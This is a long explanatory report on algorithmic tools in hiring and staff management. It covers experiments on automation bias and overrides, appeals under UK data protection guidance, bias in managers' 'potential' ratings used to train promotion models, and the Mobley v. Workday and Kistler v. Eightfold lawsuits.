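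Participants made their first choices without help. They then received recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased towards candidates of one race, or severely biased. The researchers simulated the recommendations to control the amount of bias, which they based on their earlier study of real language models. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations favoured a group, participants favoured it too, and under severe bias they chose the favoured candidates about 90% of the time. Even people who had a low opinion of the recommendations were sometimes influenced by them.

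The four candidates were equally qualified, so using the recommendation to break the tie might have seemed reasonable to participants. The harm appears only across many decisions, because the tie always breaks in favour of the same group. The participants were also volunteers in an online experiment, not recruiters who would have to work with the people they chose. The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often recruiters accept a recommendation when they can see that another candidate is better.

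The experiment does show that people with no measurable racial preference acquired one from the tool. The researchers conclude in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that policies requiring a human in the loop fall short because people can't adequately identify and correct this influence. An individual reviewer would find this especially hard, since five candidates are too few to reveal a pattern that is obvious across 1,000.

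### People who ignore a tool

Professionals relied on the tool much less in a European experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. About half made hiring decisions and the rest made lending decisions.

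The researchers had members of the public add up sets of four numbers for five minutes, and trained models to predict who would do best. The "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" model left out gender and nationality. Each HR professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, unaided or with one of the two models, and earned money according to how many sums a chosen applicant had got right. The researchers told participants whether their model took gender and nationality into account, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The researchers also showed a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics.

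Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and they followed neither closely. When a model's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher than for the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendation, and as a group they earned no more with a model than without one.

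Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Unaided, participants favoured women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair model and reversed with the generic model, which strongly favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

Participants who said they preferred a type of applicant chose that type more often, and this effect was about equally strong with either model and with none. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model to favour the applicants they already preferred, but their data suggest more narrowly that overrides preserved the bias people started with, without adding to it.

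The task favoured the models, because adding numbers against the clock leaves little room for the judgment that recruiters use when filling real jobs. The researchers also did not test their models on separate data, so the predictions may have been less accurate than they appeared. But the participants were experienced professionals with money at stake, and warning them that a tool discriminates did not make them more reluctant to follow it.

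Older evidence from real hiring also suggests that overriding a tool can make decisions less accurate. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often hired a yellow applicant over a green one ended up with people who left sooner, even when choosing from similar applicants.

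If managers had mostly been acting on useful information that the test lacked, the people they hired as exceptions should have stayed longer, but they left sooner. The researchers concluded that managers often overruled the test because they were mistaken or biased. The study did not randomize exceptions, so managers who made many may have differed in other ways that affected turnover. How long someone stays is also only one measure of a good hire. The result comes from a test that worked, and a manager who overrules a tool that predicts nothing loses no accuracy.

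### When an override corrects a tool and when it brings bias back

A recruiter might move one candidate up the list because the software missed her Polish certificate, which corrects an error, and another because he "seems like one of us", which undoes any work the vendor did to make the tool fair. The employer's records might describe both as "override, recruiter's judgment".

The reason for an override shows which of the two it is. Marta's recruiter can point to a document, and the job requires the qualification, so a second person would reach the same conclusion. A second person can't check an impression of fit or potential in this way. In interviews after the experiment, the professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they were better than a model at judging soft attributes and a candidate's particular situation. They may be right about some jobs, but the experiment provides no evidence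 for this, and a preference for people like oneself is hardest to detect in judgments of soft attributes.

An employer can treat the two kinds of override differently. A reviewer who finds a factual mistake should be able to correct it alone and immediately. A reviewer who agrees with the facts but disagrees with the score could ask a second reviewer to read the application without knowing the first reviewer's decision. If both reach the same decision, the override stands. This takes another five minutes and makes it harder for one person's preference to decide the outcome.

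Reviewers also need to know that they can't use overrides to balance the numbers between groups, which in the US would itself be disparate treatment.

### Designing reviews so that people think for themselves

The obvious way to stop a score from influencing a reviewer is to hide it until they have recorded their own judgment. Neither hiring experiment tested this, but a study in another field offers some evidence. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, than when it simply showed the suggestion with an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so reviewers will probably complain.

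Hiding the score is not enough if the list is still sorted by it. Reviewers need the applications in random order, with some high-ranked ones mixed in, or they will know they are reading the rejects. Some software may not allow this. Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources?* in 2026, and both showed the algorithm's assessment by default. Buyers would do well to ask before signing a contract whether they can switch this off.

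Judging first also removes the time saving, because the reviewer has to read the whole application. It makes most sense for a manageable group, such as the 1,000 people just below the threshold, or at interviews, where each interviewer can write down a mark before seeing anyone else's.

The ICO wants employers to record reasons as well as decisions. In its older draft guidance, *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, it advises keeping a record of each override so that the employer can evaluate both the tool and the reviewers, who may be biased themselves. The ICO is revising this draft after the change in the law, but in its newer guidance it also asks employers to record how the person was involved. Making people answer for their decisions can reduce automation bias. In a 2000 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students doing simulated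 flight tasks made fewer errors when they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

A form that asks for reasons only when the reviewer disagrees with the tool can discourage overrides, since agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a paragraph. An employer can avoid this by asking for a one-sentence reason either way, such as "no payroll experience; CV lists retail jobs only". The sentence also shows that someone read the CV.

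The professionals in the European study asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the model's had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers this guidance, feedback on outcomes, and data about their own possible biases. No experiment described here tested whether this helps. An employer could at least compare the people hired through an override, after a year, with those the tool had recommended.

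Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before screening. The test measures how quickly someone links a race with, for example, high or low status. Taking it first made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes about race and status. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could include such tests in training, but the effect may not last. Participants took the test just before choosing, when it would have been obvious that race mattered to the study. A recruiter who takes it at an annual training day may have forgotten it by the next vacancy.

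An employer can check reviewers more directly by planting known errors. It can add 20 applications that clearly meet the requirements to the review queue, give them low scores and count how many the reviewer accepts anyway. Airport security does the same when it projects images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags. The applications must be invented, so that no real applicant loses a place, and reviewers should know in advance that the employer does this. A reviewer who accepts only two of the 20 needs more time, more training or a rule that the score stays hidden.

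### Tracking overrides by group

An employer that calculates impact ratios only on the tool's recommendations will miss any bias that its reviewers add. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply for the 100 roles, and the tool advances 500 people. Reviewers read the applications of the 500 men and 500 women just below the threshold and advance 90 of them.

| | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
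|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced by the tool, out of 5,000 | 260 (5.2%) | 240 (4.8%) | 0.92 |
| Added by reviewers, out of the 500 they read | 70 (14%) | 20 (4%) | 0.29 |
| Advanced in total, out of 5,000 | 330 (6.6%) | 260 (5.2%) | 0.79 |

The tool passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it. The gap in override rates is too large to attribute to chance (z = 5.5). It could still have an innocent explanation, such as the tool underrating a kind of experience that more of the men had. The written reasons should show whether this is so. If most of the men's overrides were for a specific qualification the tool missed, the tool needs correcting, but if they were for confidence or potential, the employer should suspect the reviewers.

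The employer should do the same calculation for people the tool recommended and a reviewer rejected, since those overrides can also disadvantage a group. One vacancy is too little to judge individual reviewers on, because if five people shared the work, each made only about 18 overrides.

There is no correct overall override rate. A rate near zero may mean that the tool is good or that nobody is checking it, and only the planted applications or a review with scores hidden can show which. Setting a target would be worse than having no figure, because reviewers told to override 5% of results will do so whether or not that many are wrong.

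### Appeals that can change a result

An employer that makes solely automated decisions in the UK must let people put their case, have a person review the decision, and contest it. The ICO calls this human intervention, as distinct from human involvement, which takes place before a decision. Both roles need similar authority and training. The ICO also wants the reviewer to have all the data and original facts the tool used, and to consider any new evidence from the applicant. Spot checks do not satisfy this duty because the applicant must be able to start the review.

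In an example from the ICO's older draft, an employer uses software that is 99.9% accurate to remove applicants who don't meet the minimum criteria. With 20,000 applications, the ICO estimates that it will wrongly remove 20 suitable people. The employer accepts this error rate, tells everyone that the software removes only people who don't meet the criteria, and allows challenges. This works because those 20 people can check the criteria themselves and see the mistake. An applicant whom a tool ranks 900th can't check the result this way, because nobody knows their own proper rank, and so needs a letter as specific as Marta's.

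Employers have a month to reply to an appeal, but many finish interviewing before then, so a successful appeal can come too late to help the applicant. Under the ICO's older draft, employers should correct an error quickly enough that the applicant doesn't unfairly lose their chance. The simplest way to do this is to send rejections as soon as the tool has run, set a short period for priority challenges, and keep some interview places open until reviewers have dealt with those challenges. An applicant who challenges a rejection later still has a right to a review, and if the rejection was wrong, the employer can offer an interview for the next suitable vacancy.

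The staff time needed for reviews is hard to predict. If 95 of the 9,500 rejected applicants ask for a review and each takes 15 minutes, the employer needs about 24 hours. If 20% ask, it needs 475 hours, more than half the time it would take to read every application. DLA Piper reports that people increasingly use AI to write such requests, and finds the ICO's guidance light on how to handle them in practice. An employer can keep the workload manageable by asking applicants which fact is wrong or missing, with a box for anything else, but it should not refuse a review because the applicant left the first question blank.

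The person who reviews an appeal should preferably not have worked on the original decision, and should read the application before seeing the score. Otherwise the appeal repeats the problem Wilson and colleagues found, and adds the pressure of having to tell a colleague that the first result was wrong.

The ICO advises monitoring how often reviews change the result, because frequent changes may indicate a fault in the tool. People who spot a mistake are more likely to appeal, so if reviewers change 19 of 95 appealed decisions, it doesn't follow that a fifth of all rejections were wrong. The random sample gives a better estimate of the overall error rate, while appeals like Marta's are more useful for finding the causes of errors.

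## Using predictions about existing staff: promotion, performance and resignation

After her rejection, Marta could apply to another company, but an employee who objects to the way software scores them would have to leave their job to avoid being scored.

The employer also knows far more about its staff than about applicants. It may hold ten years of ratings, pay rises, absences, shift records and messages. Some predictions are easier to check than in hiring because the employer can see how everyone on its payroll performs. But it learns how well someone manages a team only after promoting them, so a promotion tool, like a hiring tool, lacks evidence about how the people who weren't chosen would have done.

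European data protection regulators seldom accept employees' agreement to being scored as valid consent, because people who depend on an employer for their wages can't freely refuse. Employers usually rely instead on a legal ground that doesn't require agreement, such as their own legitimate interests.

HR staff can build these models themselves, which leaves the employer with no vendor to question. The thesis *Designing for Ethical AI* tested eight automated machine learning products, which let people without data science training build a model, and lists resignation forecasts and promotion decisions among their HR uses. Most of the products left users to find bias on their own, and few could monitor it once a model was in use.

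### What a model learns from managers' ratings

The label matters even more here than in hiring, because managers produce most of the labels.

| Prediction | Usual label | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Annual rating | The employee's manager | Includes the manager's preferences |
| Performance in countable work | Sales, or problems solved per hour | Work records | Leaves out work that nobody counts |
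| Readiness for promotion | Past promotions, or a rating of "potential" | Managers | Shows whom managers favoured, not who would have done well |
| Resignation | Whether the person left | The employee's own decision | Depends partly on how the employer treated them |

Suppose a call centre rates its staff from 1 to 10 for their potential as team leaders. To keep the example simple, assume that the number of problems someone solves per hour shows exactly how good a team leader they would be. Managers give full-time staff a rating equal to that number but take two points off for anyone who works part-time. They don't realise they are doing it. Most part-time staff are women. A model trained on several thousand of these ratings then scores six people:

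| Employee | Hours | Problems solved per hour | Manager's rating | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisha | Part-time | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Beth | Part-time | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Carla | Part-time | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Dan | Full-time | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Ed | Full-time | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Finn | Full-time | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The model predicts every rating exactly, which no real tool could do, and its data have no field for sex. If the company has one vacancy, it promotes Dan, although Aisha would make a better team leader. If it has three places on a training course, Ed gets one and Beth doesn't.

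Comparing the predictions with next year's ratings would not reveal the penalty, because the same managers would take off the same two points and the women's ratings would be as low as the model predicted. A check for predictive bias would miss it for the same reason if the employer used ratings as its measure of performance. Deleting working hours from the data might not help either, because a model can often infer them from shift records. To find the penalty, the employer needs a measure that doesn't depend on managers' opinions, such as the number of problems solved, but many office jobs have no such measure.

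Bias in a rating can start with employees' ratings of themselves as well as with managers, according to a Harvard Kennedy School summary of research by Iris Bohnet and colleagues. Self-ratings may reflect stereotypes and social pressure, so an employer that trains a model on them could build that bias into its predictions.

### Ratings of potential and the gender gap in promotion

Real ratings can contain a similar penalty. Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied 29,809 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain between 2011 and 2015. Managers rated each person from 1 to 3 for past performance and for potential, using a common HR tool called the Nine Box grid. Staff saw neither rating. Performance ratings were often based on results such as sales targets, but potential ratings were forecasts, and HR specialists don't agree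 on what potential means.

Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top performance rating and 21% less likely to get the lowest. On potential, they were 28% less likely to get the top rating and 12% more likely to get the lowest. Potential was also more strongly associated with promotion than performance was. A rise from 2 to 3 in potential went with an increase of 9 percentage points in a person's annual chance of promotion, compared with 3.2 points for the same rise in performance.

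Each year the company promoted 10.98% of women and 12.62% of men. Differences in potential ratings accounted for about half of that gap. Among people with similar performance ratings, age, length of service, race and location, the gap was smaller, and potential ratings accounted for a third of it.

Women's later results did not justify their lower potential ratings. Among people with the same performance and potential ratings, women got higher performance ratings a year later and were less likely to leave the company. Managers still gave them lower potential ratings the next time. Women took only about 0.05 months more leave per year than men, and managers would have had to expect four extra months to justify the gap in potential ratings.

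The later performance ratings are also managers' opinions, and managers may be generous to women. Sales records make this less likely, because in a separate group of the company's sales staff, women sold about 6% more than men. But the data come from one retailer and end in 2015. Kordsmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Gender differences in performance and development potential and resulting impacts on promotions*, concluded that gender biases persist but are small. An employer therefore can't assume that its own ratings are as skewed as the retailer's.

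Benson and colleagues did not test an algorithm, but their findings matter for predictive tools because Workday, SAP and other widely used HR systems include the Nine Box grid, which makes these ratings an obvious choice of label for a promotion model. The bias would be easy to miss because the impact ratio for women's promotions was 0.87, which passes the four-fifths rule, while the ratio for the top potential rating was only 0.72. Small annual gaps add up over a career, and women were 48% of the company's department managers but only 14% of its district managers.

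The researchers also simulated two remedies. Ignoring potential ratings nearly closed the promotion gap, but the people chosen performed less well, because the ratings contained useful information as well as bias. Raising the potential ratings of women who had top performance ratings closed the gap and improved predicted performance. A US employer that did this would run a serious legal risk, because it would be treating people differently by sex. Managers might also rate women lower in anticipation. An employer would do better to correct how managers judge potential before it trains a model on their ratings.

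### Predictions that make themselves come true

Employers can see what happens to their existing staff, which they rarely can for applicants they rejected, but a prediction about an employee may have helped to cause the outcome.

Suppose 100 employees are equally able, and a worthless model marks 20 of them at random as having high potential. The company sends those 20 on a leadership course, which raises anyone's chance of a top rating the following year from 30% to 50%. Ten of the 20 then get a top rating, as do 24 of the other 80. The course produced the whole difference, but it makes the model look accurate. Benson and colleagues report that employers often use potential ratings to decide who gets scarce development opportunities.

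Managers' expectations may have a similar effect without any course. In a 1968 experiment, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, were about to make rapid progress. Those pupils gained more on an IQ test than the others. Later researchers found that such effects are usually small.

An employer can test its model by using a lottery to give some course places to people the model didn't select. If they do as well after the course as the people it selected, the predictions didn't improve the choice of participants.

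Predictions about resignation can distort the data in either direction. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees leave each year. A model flags the 100 people with the highest predicted risk of leaving, and 40 of them would leave if nobody acted on the prediction. That is four times the average rate, so the model is useful, but the other 60 would stay.

- If managers pass over all 100 for promotion, and this makes them a third more likely to leave, 53 will go. The model's success rate rises from 40% to 53% because of the harm it did.
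- If managers give all 100 a pay rise, and this persuades half of the likely leavers to stay, only 20 will go. The success rate falls to 20% because the model was useful.

A company that retrained the model on either year's data would be teaching it the effects of its own decisions.

The retailer's records contain evidence of both effects. Men were 32% more likely than average to leave after the company passed them over for promotion, and women were 12% more likely. For three years the company also recorded a "risk of loss" rating for each employee, and people with a high rating were 61% more likely to leave than those with a low one. Employees with higher risk ratings later received better potential ratings, more promotions and higher pay, although they performed no better.

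Managers correctly believed that women were less likely to leave, so men gained most from potential ratings used to retain staff. In a summary published with their data in 2025, Benson and colleagues attribute the gap in these ratings to this strategic retention and to stereotyping.

Even an accurate resignation model could therefore widen a pay gap if the company uses it to decide who gets a rise. To detect this, the company would need to compare who received rises in each group, because checking whom the model flagged would not show it.

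It also helps to hide the model's scores for the first six months, so that nobody can act on them while HR counts who leaves. Once managers can see the scores, HR will need to record what they do for each person the model flags, or it won't be able to interpret the results.

### How many workers are affected

Surveys differ widely on how common these tools are, mostly because they define them differently. The OECD surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about algorithmic management, which means software that fully or partly automates managers' tasks. According to its 2025 brief, 90% of American managers said their firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. But the definition includes software that only records working time, with no AI or prediction.

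Tools that evaluate workers are less common outside the US, at 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, more firms used software to reward good performance (23%) than to sanction poor performance (14%).

Workers report less evaluation by software than managers do. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues surveyed about 70,000 workers in the EU for *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (2025). Software ranked 12% of them against their colleagues, and 13% automatically received points, prizes or similar rewards for performance. Another finding was that 7% could have their shifts cancelled automatically because of a low rating.

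People in such jobs had slightly less autonomy and worked slightly more at night. But all the correlations were below 0.1, and the researchers warn that they don't establish cause. The averages also combine very different workplaces. Call centres, for example, had above-average levels of automatic ranking.

Neither survey included questions about predictions of resignation or potential. The workers' survey would probably have missed them anyway, since workers can't report a score that only HR sees.

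### Telling and consulting staff

Loi's 2020 analysis for AlgorithmWatch was an early attempt to apply AI ethics guidelines to HR analytics. Loi groups the guidelines' recommendations into four tasks: knowing, communicating, owning and improving. Employers should carry out each task for their data, their algorithm and its effects on people. For a resignation model, this means checking how accurate it is and what happens to employees it marks as likely to leave, telling staff about the model, making someone answerable for it, and correcting problems. Loi adds that HR departments need enough technical competence to understand the tools they use.

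The law is moving in the same direction. From December 2027, Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. In Spain, workers' representatives have had a right to know the rules behind such systems since 2021, and a decree in force since October 2026 gives individual employees a similar right. Germany's Works Constitution Act goes further and gives staff a say, because employers need the agreement of the works council, a body elected by staff, before introducing technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. In the UK, the ICO's 2023 guidance on monitoring workers advises employers to seek the views of staff or their representatives unless there is a good reason not to.

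Nearly two-thirds of the firms in the OECD survey said they consulted workers. But TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, says in its response, *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, that those consultations mainly involved managers. TUAC also points to Nordic evidence that these tools do less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. Unions have an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible because the people a tool rates know best what it leaves out.

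Consultation is most useful before the company has settled on a tool, when staff can still change what it does. Representatives might accept a forecast for each department and reject one for each person. The company could then tell everyone:

> Every three months, we estimate how many people are likely to leave each department of 50 or more. The estimate uses pay, time in the job and time since the last promotion. It does not use sick leave, parental leave, messages or building passes. HR sees only the total for each department. We will not use the estimate in decisions about promotion, redundancy or discipline.

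An employer often needs only the total number of resignations predicted for a department. If HR learns that the Los Angeles call centre will probably lose 60 of its 200 staff, it can look at the pay and shifts there without knowing which 60.

### Keeping help separate from discipline

Under EU and UK data protection law, an employer that collects personal data for one purpose can't reuse it for an incompatible one. A company that records who enters its building so it can account for everyone in a fire would struggle to justify using those records to predict who will resign.

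Using one score for both help and discipline creates a similar problem. In the resignation example, the model was wrong about 60 of the 100 people it marked as likely to resign. If the company only offers those people a conversation about their careers, they lose half an hour, but if it passes them over for promotion, they lose pay because of a prediction they can't see or dispute.

The company already uses its Los Angeles call-centre dashboard in disciplinary cases. Suppose team leaders also use it to decide who needs coaching. An agent might admit in a coaching session that she struggles with billing calls. If that admission later appears in a disciplinary file, her colleagues will keep quiet about their own problems, and coaching will stop working. The company can prevent this by keeping coaching notes where managers who handle discipline can't open them and deleting the notes after a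 few months.

A low score also isn't enough reason to dismiss someone. An agent may solve fewer problems per hour because colleagues transfer their hardest calls to her, and the dashboard doesn't record why a call was transferred. Someone needs to listen to a sample of her calls and hear her explanation before deciding. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, a human must decide whether to terminate a platform worker's contract or account. For ordinary employees, the general rules on solely automated decisions apply, and from July 2027 California will require corroboration of a score.

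Automatically cancelling shifts deserves the same care as dismissal, because losing every shift over a rating has much the same effect on someone whose pay depends on them.

### Where guidance is thinner than for recruitment

The UK government's guide for buyers and the ICO's 2026 evidence on automated decisions cover only recruitment. New York City's audit law also applies to promotion, but all 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues found concerned hiring. Only one of the 20 sets of guidelines that Loi analysed came from a trade union federation. Giella describes new requirements in New York, California and Connecticut for employers to disclose when AI is behind mass layoffs, but these deal with jobs that AI replaces, not employees whom it scores.

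The biggest gap is in how to test for bias. Impact ratios suit recruitment because being selected for interview is clearly a good result. Being marked as likely to resign, however, could lead to a pay rise for one employee and a missed promotion for another. An employer therefore has to calculate the ratio for the rises, promotions and training places that followed, and none of the rules described here includes a method for doing so.

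The EU may introduce more rules. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, quotes the Commission president's commitment to an initiative on algorithmic management and possible legislation on AI in the workplace, after consultation with employers and unions.

### Whether the tools are fairer than managers

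Supporters of these tools can fairly say that the alternative is a manager's unaided judgement, which underrated women at the retailer year after year. A model also applies the same rule to everyone, and an auditor can rerun it to look for bias.

In the OECD survey, American managers commonly believed that the tools reduce bias in decisions, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. The OECD asked managers for their opinions about their own workplaces and did not measure bias.

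The available experiments suggest that the answer depends on the data the tool uses. IZA's *AI as the evaluator* (2026) summarises research by Rainer Michael Rilke and Dirk Sliwka on language models that rate people's performance. In subjective reviews, the models tended to avoid low ratings, as managers do. When they had objective data, they did significantly better than people. This fits the evidence from the retailer, where a model trained on sales records would probably have favoured women slightly, and one trained on ratings of employees' potential would have favoured men.

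Even an accurate tool helps only if managers act on it. BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes a controlled experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys. When managers could choose whether to follow an algorithm's recommendations, they went back to protecting their relationships with staff, and the bias returned. But if managers had to follow the recommendations, nobody could correct the tool's mistakes, such as a low score for a call-centre agent who takes the hardest calls.

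Managers also know things that no system records. In field experiments on promotion at a large garment manufacturer in Tanzania, Ho and Huang (2025) found that giving supervisors discretion over whom to recommend revealed their private knowledge of which workers would manage well, although it also had drawbacks. A promotion model would lack that knowledge unless someone wrote it down.

None of these researchers compared promotions made with and without a predictive tool, so the claim that the tools are fairer remains unproven for promotion. A large employer could test the claim on its own records. It could have the model score everyone it promoted three years ago, using only the data available at the time, and check whether those scores or the managers' old ratings better predicted results such as sales or staff turnover in their new teams. It would need to do this separately for men and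 women.

Range restriction would favour the model in this comparison, because the company chose these people largely by their managers' ratings. A narrow win for the model would therefore be only weak evidence that it predicts better.

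## Dividing responsibility between employer and vendor, and monitoring a tool in use

Before an employer can test a promotion model against its own records, someone needs the authority to order the test and to switch the model off if it does badly. The employer may also need data that the vendor holds. Employers should settle who has that authority and how they will get the data before the tool goes live, because once something has gone wrong, the employer and the vendor each have a reason to blame the other.

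### Who answers for a tool inside the employer

Each tool on the employer's list needs a named owner, a senior person who decides whether and how the company uses it. For the CV ranker at the company with six offices, this would probably be the head of recruitment. A committee makes a poor owner because a fault may need a decision the same day. But a head of recruitment whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly has a reason to keep a faulty ranker running. In that case a second person, such as the head of compliance, should also have the power to suspend it.

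Suppose Marta Zielińska's reply to her rejection reveals that the ranker doesn't recognise foreign payroll certificates. The work might divide like this:

| Who | Usual responsibility | What they do about the certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Whether and how the company uses the tool | Stops automatic rejections for payroll jobs |
| HR staff | Job criteria, notices, training of reviewers | List the foreign certificates that the job accepts |
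| Legal and data protection staff | Which rules apply, impact assessments, contracts | Check whether the fault amounts to indirect discrimination |
| Analyst | Logs, selection rates, tests | Finds the other applicants affected and scores them again |
| Vendor | How the model works, and its own testing | Corrects the software and warns its other clients |

EU and UK law requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who has to check independently how the organisation uses personal data. The officer shouldn't own the tool, because the owner makes the decisions that the officer checks.

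### Controllers and processors

Data protection law in the EU and UK distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on a controller's instructions. An employer that screens applicants is a controller. A vendor that only scores those applicants for the employer is a processor. Each company's role depends on what it does, even if the contract labels it differently.

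If the ranker's vendor also uses the London applicants' CVs to improve a model that it sells to all its customers, it is a controller for that use, because it chose the purpose itself. It needs its own legal ground, and candidates have to be told. The ICO found that some vendors it audited got this wrong. Pymetrics' practice of reusing game results for 330 days raises a similar question, because one employer can hardly instruct the vendor on how to handle applications to another.

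If the employer and vendor decide together how to use the data, they are joint controllers and must agree on who does what, but a candidate can exercise their rights against either. A candidate harmed by unlawful processing can claim compensation from the controller, and also from a processor that broke its own duties or ignored the controller's instructions. If both are responsible, either may have to pay the full amount and can then recover the other's share.

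### Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as the employer's agent

Under US discrimination law, a vendor's liability can depend on whether it counts as an employer. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued the HR software company Workday rather than the employers he had applied to. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying.

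Federal anti-discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be an agent, even if an employer used one to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in the choice. Lin also considered a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Because the employer wouldn't know, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

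Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself, and the claim that it discriminated intentionally. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether Workday acted as an agent or whether its tools are biased. It did establish, at least in Lin's court, that vendors can be liable as agents.

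In the same court's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to bring their age claims together. The ruling applied a lenient test, and its only direct effect was to let people receive notice of the case and join it. More than 15,000 have joined.

Four further rulings followed in 2026:

- Lin allowed applicants to bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. On 6 July she refused Workday permission to appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a log of the case. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the statute gives this protection only to employees, so a later appeal could end the age claim.
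- On 22 June she ruled on California's discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that a vendor can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are. The law can also protect applicants in other states if the vendor acted from California.
- In the same order she let a disability claim continue. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the allegation that the software uses signs of illness such as gaps in a person's employment history.
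- She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

Workday denies the allegations. It says that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that its customers decide whom to reject, that two companies built the three features in dispute, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 that had not.

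The last argument is weaker than it looks, because most job applications fail wherever they are sent. Plaintiffs would report rejections from both sets of employers even if the software made rejection more common in one. A fair comparison would need the rejection rates of similar applicants. But the plaintiffs need such evidence too, and Workday says their expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on causation. In January, Lin also questioned whether their lawyers could handle a class action. The hearing on both motions is on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, Mobley and the other named plaintiffs can still pursue their own claims, but few of the 15,000 are likely to sue alone.

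None of this relieves employers of liability. Lin's 2024 order repeats the Supreme Court's view that an employer cannot escape discrimination law by delegating to someone else. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October Connecticut has also barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

### Kistler v. Eightfold: scores as consumer reports

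Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in a California state court on 20 January 2026 (*Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*). They brought their claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law of 1970, and two California statutes, and the case does not depend on discrimination. Eightfold's customers include Microsoft and Chevron, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026).

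The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act covers companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people in order to sell reports on them. An employer that buys such a report must tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting anyone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy. The company that sells the report must get the employer to certify that it will follow these rules, and must investigate errors that people point out. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* describes allegations that Eightfold did not obtain this certification.

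If the act covered the CV ranker, American applicants in Marta's position could correct a missing certificate before being rejected rather than after. Wilful violations cost $100 to $1,000 per person, so violations affecting all 2,000 applicants for one vacancy could cost $200,000 to $2 million.

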